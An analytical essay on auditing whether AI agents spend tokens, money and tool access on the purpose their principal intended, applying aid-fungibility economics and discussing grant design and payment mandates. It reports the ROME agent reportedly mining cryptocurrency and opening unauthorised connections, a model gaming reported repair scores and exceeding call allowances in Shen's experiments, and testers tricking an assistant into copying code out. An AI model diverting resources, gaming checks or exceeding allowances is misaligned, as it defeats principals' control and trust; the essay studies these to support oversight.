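# Checking whether an AI agent spends granted resources on the purpose its principal intended

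## What it means for an agent to spend a grant as intended

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. To do this, it needs resources such as computing capacity, access to other software and sometimes money. Whoever supplies them tends to have a use in mind, and may later want to know whether the agent spent them on it. Central governments have long asked the same question about the towns they subsidise, and aid donors have asked it about the governments they support. Economists who studied those cases worked out most of the concepts needed here.

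The principal is the party that gives the resource and whose purpose it should serve. In 1973, the economist Ross defined the agent as someone who acts for or on behalf of the principal "in a particular domain of decision problems". A grant is an amount of compute, tool access or money that the principal gives the agent on top of what it already has. The designated purpose is the use that the principal names when giving the grant. The agent may spend an earmarked grant only on that purpose, but may spend an unrestricted grant on any of its tasks.

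Money is measured in dollars or euros, and compute in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or in hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs such models. Tool access is harder to measure. One can count calls to the tool or the hours a permission stays open, but a day's access to a customer database allows one query or ten thousand, and a single bad query may do all the harm. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) therefore lists risk, meaning the probability of an unrecoverable error, alongside money, time and tokens as terms in which a principal might state an agent's budget.

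Foster also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. An earmark limits only its authority. An agent given tokens for one job can still spend them on another, because nothing in the tokens themselves prevents it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same gap in the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who hold power on behalf of others. The law allows them to use that power for a narrower range of purposes than they are able to.

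### Two million tokens for tests

A hypothetical coding agent has a budget of 10 million tokens a month. It spends 3.0 million on writing tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should, and 7.0 million on other work. The company that runs it wants better-tested code, so it gives the agent another 2.0 million tokens earmarked for tests. At the end of the month, the company's ledger, which records the date, run and use of every expense, lists all 2.0 million under tests. However, total spending on tests has risen by only 1.1 million, to 4.1 million.

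| Millions of tokens in the month | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, from the agent's own budget | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Tests, from the grant | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tests, total | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Other work, from the agent's own budget | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| All spending | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The agent moved 0.9 million of its own tokens from testing to other work. It could do this because tokens are fungible, or interchangeable, so a token received for tests can free one that the agent would otherwise have spent on tests. This withdrawal of an agent's own resources from the designated purpose is called displacement.

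*What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1999) explains the mechanism with a primary school. If a donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway, the donor has really financed whatever the government does with the money it saved. The World Bank has known this since at least the 1950s, when some member countries complained that it lent only for infrastructure when they wanted to borrow for health and education. Its president told them to pay for those with the funds that the infrastructure loans freed up.

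A model proposed by Devarajan and colleagues offers one explanation for why a recipient might withdraw only some of its own money from the aided good. The recipient wants to spend a share α of its own revenue on that good, the donor wants spending there to reach a larger share β, and the donor gives exactly the difference. The recipient faces a penalty of θ, such as a smaller grant next year, for each dollar by which spending falls short of the donor's target. If θ is zero, the recipient treats the earmarked money like any other income. Once θ reaches (β − α)/β, it spends everything as the donor wished. Values in between lead to partial displacement.

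The model fits the coding agent if we assume that the agent's preferences have the model's simple form (constant budget shares) and that the company wants 5.0 million tokens spent on tests. Then α is 0.3, β is 0.5, and a penalty of 0.4 tokens per token of shortfall would be enough for full compliance. The 4.1 million in the ledger corresponds to a penalty of about 0.19. It is fairly clear what such a penalty consists of for a government, but not for a piece of software.

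A recipient can withdraw no more of its own spending on a purpose than it was already making, a limit that Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu show with a kinked budget line in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*. The coding agent was spending 3.0 million of its own tokens on tests and the grant was 2.0 million, so it could have moved 2.0 million of its own tokens elsewhere and left testing unchanged, while its ledger correctly showed the whole grant spent on tests. Had the grant been 5.0 million, an agent that kept to the earmark would have had to spend at least 5.0 million on tests, whatever it preferred. An earmark smaller than the agent's existing spending on the purpose therefore does not by itself force the agent to spend more on it.

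Displacement varies a good deal, at least among governments. Feyzioglu and colleagues studied 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990. A dollar lent for transport and communication raised spending in that sector by 92 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from the full dollar. Loans for energy and agriculture looked fungible in their basic estimates, with governments moving their own money elsewhere. The main estimates for education and health were too imprecise to show whether those loans were fungible. They suggest that transport may differ because lenders there often require the country to pay part of the cost, and because a project such as a bridge has to be built whole.

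Displacement can even exceed the grant. The blog post *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* reports an estimate from The Lancet that for each dollar of health aid, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money to other uses. At the upper end, health spending would fall because of the aid. According to the post, the figures are doubtful because the data have large gaps, but such displacement is possible, and agents could cause it too. A coding agent that took the grant to mean testing was now covered might withdraw 2.5 million of its own tokens from testing.

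It is tempting to think that a principal could prevent all this by giving something less interchangeable than tokens. Barder, in *Fungibility and sloppy thinking*, argues that this is a mistake. He once gave his partner a painting that she would otherwise have bought herself, and she spent her own money on an ornament. A painting is about as far from fungible as an object gets. What mattered was that she could rearrange the rest of her spending. By the same reasoning, a grant of access to a test-generating tool, useless for anything else, would still free whatever tokens the agent had been spending on writing tests by hand. (Barder would rather keep the word "fungible" for the asset itself. The looser usage is too well established to avoid.)

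### Traced, additional and intended use

Did the coding agent spend the grant as intended? The phrase has at least three meanings, and they give different answers.

Traced use is the amount of the grant recorded as spent on the designated purpose. Here it is all 2.0 million tokens.

Additional use is how much the grant raised total spending on the purpose. Here it is 4.1 minus 3.0, or 1.1 of the 2.0 million granted. This calculation needs the left-hand column of the table, which describes a hypothetical month without the grant. We can fill in that column only because the example is invented. A real principal might use last month's figures instead, but Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that a recipient's own resources can change a good deal from one year to the next, and if the change is large relative to the grant, past spending is a poor guide to what the recipient would have spent without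 it.

Intended use is the allocation the principal would have chosen with the agent's information. We don't yet know the intended use of the coding agent's grant, and neither the ledger nor the table contains it.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the coding agent had breached the earmark by charging the entire grant to new features, but had also moved 2.0 million tokens of its own from features to tests. Traced use would be zero, but additional use would be complete, with testing at 5.0 million tokens. An auditor would object to the breach even though the company got all the testing it intended. The blog post *the fungible and the furious* illustrates the distinction with groceries. Someone who receives £40 for food and spends it on DVDs has misapplied the gift, while someone who uses a £40 supermarket voucher at the supermarket and then spends less of their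 own money there has displaced it.

Barder thinks that only the first of these counts as misuse. He says a donor should ask whether the aid went where it was supposed to go, and ask separately whether its wider effects, including displacement, made it good value. A reader named David objects in the comments that this is too permissive. If donor and government have agreed that the money is to expand health services, and the government uses it to pay for the services it already had, the donor may fairly feel deceived. I think Barder's distinction survives this objection, but David shows that a charge of misuse depends on what the two sides agreed. "Two million tokens for tests" could mean "pay for tests with these" or "do two million tokens' more testing than you would have done". The coding agent did what the first reading required but fell well short of the second.

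An agent that falls short on additional use isn't necessarily disloyal. If nearly every new test repeated an old one by the time testing reached 4.1 million tokens, and a fault in the payment code needed urgent work, a company that knew this would have moved the 0.9 million itself. But the table would be identical if the untested code was full of faults and the agent preferred features because its training had rewarded finishing them. Devarajan and colleagues make the same point about governments. If donor and recipient wanted the same things, fungibility wouldn't matter, and where they differ, its importance still depends on whether the released money goes to pyramids or health clinics. Full additional use doesn't prove that the agent spent the grant as intended, either. An agent that spent 5.0 million tokens on tests, the last million on worthless ones, would pass on traced and additional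 use but fail on intended use.

In either case, the 0.9 million was spent on work the company had authorised. This distinguishes displacement from diversion, which is spending on a purpose the principal did not authorise. The team behind an AI agent called ROME reported such a diversion, of GPUs.

### Hidden action and hidden information

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides principals' problems into two types. In hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, only a result that depends partly on chance. For example, a patient can't check how diligent the doctor was, and whether the patient recovers is weak evidence of it. In hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one.

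The example involves both hidden action and hidden information. Better records help the company check whether the tokens booked to tests were used for tests, which is hidden action. But even perfect records would not show whether further tests were worth writing, which is hidden information. Intended use is therefore much harder to establish than traced use.

Recent work applies the scheme to language models but narrows it slightly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes hidden information as something the agent knows about its own type before the principal delegates the task. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise places hidden characteristics before delegation and hidden actions after it. Arrow's wider version is more useful for grants, because the coding agent learns most of what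 it knows about the value of another test during the month, as it spends the grant.

Rauba and colleagues give good reasons why an AI agent's principal, which may be another AI system, sees so little. The agent works from text that the principal hasn't read, its parameters are very hard to interpret, and its explanation of a decision may leave out the reasoning that led to it. They call the resulting gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it got "agency loss". They also argue that language models acquire goals of their own, citing experiments in which models faced replacement in simulated settings. Kolt finds the evidence that agents pursue self-interest limited, though growing. The framework doesn't require agents to have their own goals because, as Kolt observes, an agent can fail its user without pursuing its own interests.

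Two things change when the agent is software. The first helps the principal, who can measure what the agent would have spent without the grant. An aid donor has to guess at this, because no one can run a finance ministry through the same year both with and without the aid. A company can start copies of its coding agent from the same code and task list, give the grant to a random half, and compare what the two groups spend on tests. The runs will differ somewhat by chance, so the company needs a fair number of them, but they use only tokens, and a short task can often replace a month-long one.

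Agency theory relies heavily on pay, which may not influence an AI agent. Rauba and colleagues give the example of an employer who cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. Under a fixed wage, the miner is lazy and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, payable only if the miner brings in a rich find ($2,000 of gold rather than $500), gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works only if the miner wants the $100. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent goes about its task, and finds it unclear how anyone could impose a fine or social disapproval on one. Developers can reward and penalise a model during training, but a company that rents the finished agent usually plays no part in that. The company can cut next month's grant, but it would have to find out by experiment whether the prospect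 of a cut affects what the agent does this month.

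## Decide which kind of misuse to look for

The company in the example wanted 5.0 million tokens spent on tests, but only 4.1 million were. It might call the shortfall misuse, but misuse can mean several failures, each with its own evidence and remedy. If the company hasn't decided which one it suspects, it can find something suspicious in almost any month's records.

The coding agent would commit diversion, or unauthorised spending, if it used the tokens to do paid work for a stranger. Expansion is unrequested work that serves the authorised purpose, such as rewriting the documentation of every function the agent tests. Waste is spending on the right work that achieves much less than it could have, for example on hundreds of redundant tests. Overspending is exceeding the grant, for example by using 2.6 million tokens when only 2.0 million were granted. In a misreading, the agent serves a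 purpose that it wrongly takes to be the principal's. It might think "tests" means load tests, which measure how much traffic a program can handle, when the company wanted to check that the program gives correct results.

The table sets out what a company could expect to find in each case.

| Failure | Ledger | Output | Comparison with copies that got no grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Charges that match no assigned task, or charges to tests at times when the agent wrote none | Fewer tests than the charges should have bought | Spending on an end that the copies leave alone; if they pursue it too, the grant is not the cause |
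| Expansion | Charges to neighbouring tasks, or unusually large charges to tests | Usable work that nobody requested | A wider range of tasks |
| Waste | Every charge in order | Many tokens per useful test | More spending on tests, but hardly more faults found |
| Overspending | Charges above 2.0 million tokens | Possibly excellent | Total spending higher by more than the grant |
| Misreading | Charges that all fit one wrong meaning of "tests" | Competent work of the wrong kind | The extra spending goes to the wrong kind of work |

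Some of these boundaries depend on how the principal worded the purpose. If the purpose is "tests", new documentation falls outside it, but if the purpose is "more reliable code", the agent could argue that documentation counts. Misreading and diversion can also produce identical ledgers, since both send tokens somewhere the principal did not want. Explaining the purpose again can help distinguish them. An agent that had misread the purpose should change course, so if it continues with load tests after a clear explanation, it probably did not just misread the purpose.

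Displacement has no row of its own because it is a failure only under some terms. If the company meant the grant to buy extra tests, the coding agent may have misread the grant. Waste is possible under any terms because nobody has looked at the tests yet.

### The ROME case

The best-known report of diversion by an AI agent concerns ROME, an open-source model built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The primary account is a few paragraphs in the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025). The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. In each attempt, or episode, ROME could call tools and run code inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems.

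Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Other traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, either badly configured limits on outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals and in several different runs.

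The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and the records of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

According to the team, the agent used GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. It also opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside Alibaba's cloud. Neither action was requested in a task prompt or required by the tasks. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning.

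The logs are the best evidence here. Matching timestamps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team's platform can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and when many episodes are running, any alert will coincide with some of them. The team says that the traffic matched specific episodes, but not how many alerts there were, how many episodes were running, or how often the agent used its tools without setting off an alert. Logs that tie a command to the traffic it caused would avoid this problem, but the team's account of the incident reproduces none.

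There is even less evidence for mining. The team first reports traffic "consistent with" mining, and a paragraph later states as an observation that the agent had used GPUs for it. The team doesn't give GPU-hours, duration, cost or quantity of coins, or explain how code running in a sandbox got access to GPUs reserved for training. It says it later analysed the logs of the entire dataset statistically, so it probably has counts, but it published only the categories it sorted the problems into.

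Several explanations remain. An intruder working independently of the agent is unlikely if the match with specific episodes holds. Badly configured limits could explain how the traffic got out, but not what produced it. Poisoned software is harder to rule out. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that ran a package containing a hidden mining program would have started the mining. The activity would then appear in the agent's own logs at the matching time, with nothing about money in its reasoning. The team knows about this danger, since it later planted malicious files in repositories to train the model to avoid them. The model may also have reproduced mining commands from its training data, which included much public code and many terminal sessions.

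The address that was to receive the coins would help decide between these. An address already known from malware would suggest a poisoned package or a copied command. If the agent had created the address during the run, the mining would be much harder to explain without some kind of plan.

The phrase "instrumental side effects" leaves it unclear whether the agent was mining to achieve a goal, because an instrumental action is a means to a further end, while a side effect is something nobody was aiming at. The team names no end that the coins would have served, and it doesn't claim that mining improved the agent's scores. Its account supports the modest conclusion that code the agent ran probably used the company's resources for something the company had not authorised. The team offers no direct evidence that the agent was pursuing money or anything else.

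Later coverage hasn't added any. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) relies on the team's paper. The OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, and its explanation for including the case opens with an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot. A principal should count the paper and these two items as a single report.

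The team's first sign of the mining came from a firewall, whereas a ledger of GPU-hours might well have listed it as training. Whatever the cause was, a principal who suspects diversion needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own bookkeeping.

### Large bills without a rival objective

Several AI agents and projects have spent startling amounts in ways that look like misuse, but nothing about these cases suggests that the software was pursuing its own goal.

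In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The scan was meant to find out which machines respond, and on which channels. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, so that it could scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". One of those servers could have carried 20 gigabits per second, and most machines on DN42 are small rented ones that hardly require such speed. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

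The servers were for the scan, so this was mainly waste. It was overspending only if the operator had set a limit, and full account access with a deadline doesn't sound like a limit. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a first-hand account by the network engineer Lan Tian, describes the agent building a website that noted how people in the network's chat channel behaved. If the operator never asked for that, there was also some expansion, because the agent took on a neighbouring task by itself. Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and to catch it in "tarpits", traps that keep automated visitors busy. Other people may therefore have caused some of the bill.

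An accounting agent spent far more in far less time when it got stuck in a loop and made over 15,000 calls to outside software in less than an hour, at roughly $3 each. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays the case study from Google's security firm Mandiant. The loop also disrupted live business transactions, and no attacker was involved.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a cause, which he credits to Mandiant's report. The agent was reconciling a financial firm's accounts when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. Churchill, whose company runs agents, blames the lack of a spending cap that would have stopped it. If he is right about the cause, the agent was doing its assigned job throughout, though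 very badly. Examining the calls could test this explanation. Thousands of attempts to repair the same record would fit it, while calls to services unrelated to the accounts would count against it.

The Financial Times reported on internal discussions at Amazon about an attempt to match information about authors with product listings, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, the project cost $1.8 million, went 860% over budget and failed, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. Those figures imply an original budget of about $190,000. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* mentions a second project, for financial auditing tools, with about $541,000 in unexpected costs. It also quotes a senior employee who found it hard to work out what anything involving AI costs.

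This is the clearest overspending of the three, because there was a budget to exceed, but it is much less clear that an agent did it. If engineers decided how many records to send to the model, and how often, the overspending was theirs. The project's failure doesn't prove waste, since a sensible attempt at a hard problem can fail. A cheaper way to get the same result would be better evidence. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* lists some candidates that Amazon sells to customers, such as reusing stored results and sending work to less expensive models.

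In all three cases, poor planning or a simple fault would be enough to produce the bill. An agent with a secret objective might also run up a large bill, so the size of the bill does little to distinguish a secret objective from a mistake. To tell them apart, the principal has to know what the money bought.

### When someone else is spending

Before accusing an agent of misuse, a principal should check that the agent did the spending. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the AI models there. One of them made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 60,000 an hour, and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The accounting agent made about 15,000 calls an hour. Both would appear as a sudden spike in a ledger that records only the account,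 the time and the cost.

Theft doesn't always produce a spike in usage. One group of attackers tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. In another break-in, the attackers kept their access through an account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills, which someone reading the ledger might well overlook.

Outsiders can also misuse resources through the agent. Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an account that the testers controlled, on a site the company had approved. The code went where it would have gone in a diversion, but the assistant had been told that the work was authorised, so this is closer to a misreading that someone else caused. A reviewer could tell the two apart from the instructions the agent received, but not from a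 record of its spending.

### Writing the suspicion down

Before looking at the data, the principal writes a few sentences stating which failure it suspects, what it expects to find if the suspicion is right, and what would count against the suspicion.

One reason to decide first is that checking for every kind of misuse produces false alarms. Five failures and three kinds of evidence make fifteen comparisons. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious in a month when the agent did nothing wrong. The probability that at least one looks suspicious is then 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A principal who checks everything and then picks whatever looks worst would accuse a blameless agent about every other month. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would differ, but the risk of a false accusation remains.

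Nobody at Alibaba seems to have suspected mining in advance. A principal can't ignore an unexpected sign of misuse just because it wasn't on the list, but it can treat the sign as a new suspicion and test it on what happens next. After the first alerts, for instance, the ROME team could have predicted in writing that, if the agent was the source, the next violation would come from a machine where it was running code at the time. A violation from a machine where the agent wasn't running code would have counted against the suspicion.

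For the coding agent, the company might suspect that the agent misread the grant as meant for tests it would have written anyway. It would then expect agents with the grant to spend much less than 2.0 million tokens more on tests than copies without it. It might count an increase of 1.5 million or more as evidence against a misreading. It could also conclude that misreading is probably not the reason if the agent still withdraws its own tokens from testing after the company has told it plainly that the grant is for extra tests.

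The actual increase was 1.1 million, so the first condition does not rule out the suspicion. Without a figure written down beforehand, the company could have called the 1.1 million a success, because it is more than half the grant, or a failure, because 0.9 million is missing.

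## Write the grant so that its use can be checked

"Two million tokens for tests" is a poor grant because it leaves out most of what the company and its agent could later disagree about. The company hasn't stated whether it wants the agent to write tests or to reduce faults, when the tokens expire, or what should happen to the 3.0 million tokens the agent already spends on tests. It can settle all of this beforehand in a few lines.

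### The terms

The purpose can be an activity, an output or an outcome. "Spend these tokens on writing tests" names an activity. A good ledger is enough to check it, but the agent can comply by writing worthless tests. "Deliver tests that pass review" names an output. The company can count those tests once it has decided what a reviewer should accept, but the count won't show whether the agent would have written them anyway. The outcome the company wants is fewer faults reaching customers. That also depends on how much new code was released that month and how heavily customers used it, so one month with few faults is weak evidence of what the 2.0 million tokens achieved.

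The company can restrict the grant to an activity and give the intended outcome as the reason. For example, it can grant tokens for writing tests so that fewer faults reach customers. An agent that knows the reason has less excuse for writing load tests. The company should add that the reason doesn't expand the permitted uses of the tokens, or the agent could use them to write new documentation.

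The grant's unit matters because an agent may be able to choose between models. A grant in dollars, unlike one in tokens, gives the agent a reason to pick a cheaper model, which may write worse tests. Language models also reread the earlier text of a task at each step. On long tasks this can use more tokens than writing does, so the company should decide whether rereading counts toward the grant.

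The period a grant covers determines which spending the company will compare. If the grant covers only May, the agent could put off some of April's tests until May. Test spending would then rise in May without any extra testing over the two months, and the company would notice this only if it also looked at April.

A coding agent may also hand part of its work to other agents. If the company allows this, the same earmark has to apply to those agents, and their spending has to count towards the same 2.0 million. Otherwise the records may show that the coding agent transferred resources to another agent, but not how that agent used them.

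Finally, the company has to decide what happens to leftover tokens. Letting them expire can encourage waste. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studied procurement by the US federal government, where budgets expire at the end of the financial year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up nearly 9% of the year's total. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings, which suggests that the rush wasn't just careful agencies spending reserves they might have held back for emergencies.

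An agent with 0.6 million tokens left on the last day of the month could likewise spend them on redundant tests, and traced use would still be the full 2.0 million. Letting the agent carry tokens over removes the reason to rush, but next month's figures then include two grants. If the company instead releases the remainder for any work, an agent that prefers building features has a reason not to write tests. AI agents may not rush as officials do, and the company can find out by checking whether tests from the last few days of the month catch fewer faults per token than earlier ones.

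### Four forms of grant

None of these terms stops the agent from withdrawing its own tokens from testing. Whether it does so depends more on how the company provides the grant. The plain lump sum row in the table shows the example unchanged. The other rows assume an agent that knows the rules and, as in the earlier model, prefers to devote a constant 30% of its resources to tests.

| Form of grant (millions of tokens) | Agent's own tokens on tests | Company's tokens on tests | Total on tests |
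|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum earmarked for tests | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Lump sum, with own test spending of at least 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Company pays half of each test token | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Company repays up to 2.0 for extra tests on delivery | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The plain lump sum is the easiest to administer, because the company only has to check charges to the grant, but it does nothing to prevent displacement.

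A floor under the agent's own spending on tests deals with displacement directly. If the agent must keep spending 3.0 million of its own tokens on tests, the total has to reach 5.0 million. But the company then has to watch all 12.0 million tokens, because the agent could label feature work as testing to meet the floor. The floor also blocks sensible decisions, such as moving tokens from tests to an urgent repair in the payment code. And the 3.0 million figure goes out of date. If a big release would have led the agent to spend 3.6 million of its own tokens on tests one month, it could withdraw 0.6 million and still comply.

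US law has a more flexible version for federal school grants, known as "supplement, not supplant". Under the statute, reproduced in the Arizona Department of Education's *Welcome to Supplement, not Supplant*, recipients may use the money only to add to the state and local funds that would have been available without it. Nobody can observe what those funds would have been, so the law requires school districts to show instead that their method of dividing state and local money, which can be observed, doesn't give a school less because it receives federal aid. A formula that ignores the federal grant would meet this requirement.

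The company could copy this by having its scheduling software allocate the agent's own 10.0 million tokens before the grant enters the calculation. The amount for tests could then change with the month's needs. But the school test covers how a district divides its money among schools, and doesn't by itself prevent the district from spending less on all of them in later years.

Fungibility weakens a matching grant less than a lump sum, because the agent must give up more testing for each token it moves to other work. Under a lump sum, an agent that cuts one token of testing gains one token for other work. When the company supplies half of each test token, the agent gains only half a token, because it loses the company's half. Tokens are still interchangeable, but the agent can't collect the match without putting in tokens of its own. If it withdrew 0.9 million of its own tokens, it would lose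 0.9 million of the company's as well, and testing would fall from 6.0 to 4.2 million.

Let *p* be the fraction of test tokens that the agent supplies, with the company supplying the rest. An agent that always devotes 3.0 million of its own tokens to tests then gets 3.0/*p* million tokens of testing. At *p* = 0.5 this is 6.0 million, more than the company wanted, and the company supplies 3.0 million of it. At *p* = 0.6, testing comes to exactly 5.0 million, and the company supplies 2.0 million, or 40%. This share equals the penalty of 0.4 that produced full compliance in the model by Devarajan and colleagues, since a penalty on each missing test token is in effect a discount on each one the agent spends.

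All of this assumes that the agent does more testing when the company covers half of it. An agent that always puts exactly 3.0 million tokens into testing, matched or not, would use 1.5 million of its own, take 1.5 million from the company and put the tokens it saved into features, so the match would add no testing. The company also can't know in advance how many tokens it will contribute. It could cap its half-share at 2.0 million, but the match would then end when testing reached 4.0 million, and the agent in the table would stop there.

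With payment on delivery, the company checks the agent's results instead of its spending. The agent writes tests with its own tokens, and the company repays it for those that pass review. The company should repay only tests beyond the number that the usual 3.0 million tokens cover. If it repaid the agent from the first test, the agent could collect all 2.0 million for tests it would have written anyway. The table assumes that every extra test passes. When one fails, the agent loses the tokens it spent on it, which discourages waste if the agent cares about its remaining budget. However, somebody has to review the tests, and an agent with no tokens to spare can't start.

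Payment by results also rewards whatever satisfies the reviewer. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, with a reward that depended on the published reports. During training, the reported score rose close to its maximum while the model actually repaired less. A company that pays for tests on delivery should therefore run them itself, preferably on code with known faults.

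### Signed mandates and shared limits

Developers of payment systems have already had to turn such terms into rules that software can check. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Under AP2, a user who won't be present at the purchase signs two "open mandates" in advance, one limiting what the agent may buy and the other how it may pay.

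AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts the mandates, and the user approves them on a screen that no language model may operate. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits, and the firms that handle the payment check the payment. These checks must use deterministic code, because a language model could make mistakes or be manipulated into allowing an exception.

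A user can set quite specific limits by listing acceptable items and merchants. For example, a mandate for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks doesn't allow a basket with both pairs of shoes. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can also include a list of permitted payees, a range for the amount and, where the agent may reuse the mandate, a total budget. A preference such as "close to the main stage" is harder to specify. Someone has to translate it into a list of acceptable seats, and if the agent does this badly, the user may sign a mandate that misstates what they wanted.

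AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An agent that has presented one open mandate may not present another until it receives a rejection, which is meant to stop it from approving several purchases on the same authority. The specification does not cover how one agent might pass a mandate to another, so a principal whose agent uses helpers would have to write terms for that.

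Mandates are good evidence of traced use. The merchant's copy covers the goods, and the payment firms' copy covers the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a companion specification for online shops, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds. Together with the receipts, the mandates show what the user approved and what the agent bought. They can't show additional use, because every signature would still be valid if the coding agent bought a test-writing service and then cut its own testing.

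Small limits can also add up to more than the principal meant to allow. Suppose an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $500 a month. Adding a fourth supplier raises its possible monthly spending from $1,500 to $2,000, even though each limit is still $500. The payments company Dakota therefore requires a cap on the total amount or number of the agent's payments before anyone can add a payee. Dakota's software reports what remains under both the per-payee and overall limits, because an agent that doesn't check both may schedule a payment that fails when it falls due days later.

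Accounts create the same problem. In another of Shen's tasks, the model completed jobs using its own computation and calls to an outside service. Its instructions set a single allowance for all accounts together, but the software didn't block calls beyond it. When trained to get more work done, the model did more work, which Shen verified independently, but it also made more unauthorised calls. In one experiment, the model could profit by breaking a rule in a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 training updates, it did so in 97.9% of attempts at a task of this kind.

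Shen designed these conflict tasks so that some violation always earned more than the best honest strategy, and the model had only about 4 billion parameters. The 97.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed agents exceed their allowances. For a principal, the more useful finding is that the extra calls produced real work, so a company that looked only at output would have seen the agent's performance improve.

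Shen also trained models with a fixed deduction for any violation. In theory, compliance becomes the better strategy once the deduction exceeds the most extra reward a violation could earn. On 32 new tasks whose evidence requirements changed along the way, this training raised the share completed without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, and the model still did all the work. A company that only rents its agent can instead have the service count calls across accounts and refuse any beyond the total.

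### What the agent may do with what it buys

Suppose a task allows an agent to spend $20 on a rented computer that can only read certain data. The agent orders one at an allowed price from an approved merchant, but the machine arrives with administrator credentials and access to outside networks. Zhu and Wang (2026) use this example in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* to show that a valid purchase doesn't settle what the agent may do with what it bought. The same order could have produced a harmless machine and left identical payment records, so checking those records can't distinguish the two cases.

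Some misuse involves no spending. An agent that is allowed one helper could sign up under four names and get four free helpers without touching its budget. A refund can also fail as a safeguard, because the agent may get its money back and keep a working password. Zhu and Wang also describe permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading sensitive data and publishing to the internet. A spending limit can't allow either permission while forbidding the combination.

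They propose holding every new resource in quarantine. A separate program, called a broker, queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do and compares this with the task's permissions. Only then does it let the agent use the resource, through a connection that the broker controls. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the result mainly shows that the rules work as designed. The guarantees also depend on everything the agent acquires passing through the broker. An agent that could open its own connection to an outside machine, as ROME reportedly did, might bypass the broker.

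A principal may not need the whole system. Zhu and Wang accept that a mandate with a suitable custom condition could carry enough information, and AP2 allows such conditions. For example, if the coding agent may buy a test-writing service, the grant could state that the service may read the code but not change it, and that its key works only for test jobs and only until the grant ends. Ordinary limits on computing don't cover such conditions. As Foster points out, containers, the sealed environments where much modern software runs, can restrict the resources a program uses but don't connect that use to a goal.

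### Telling the agent about its limit

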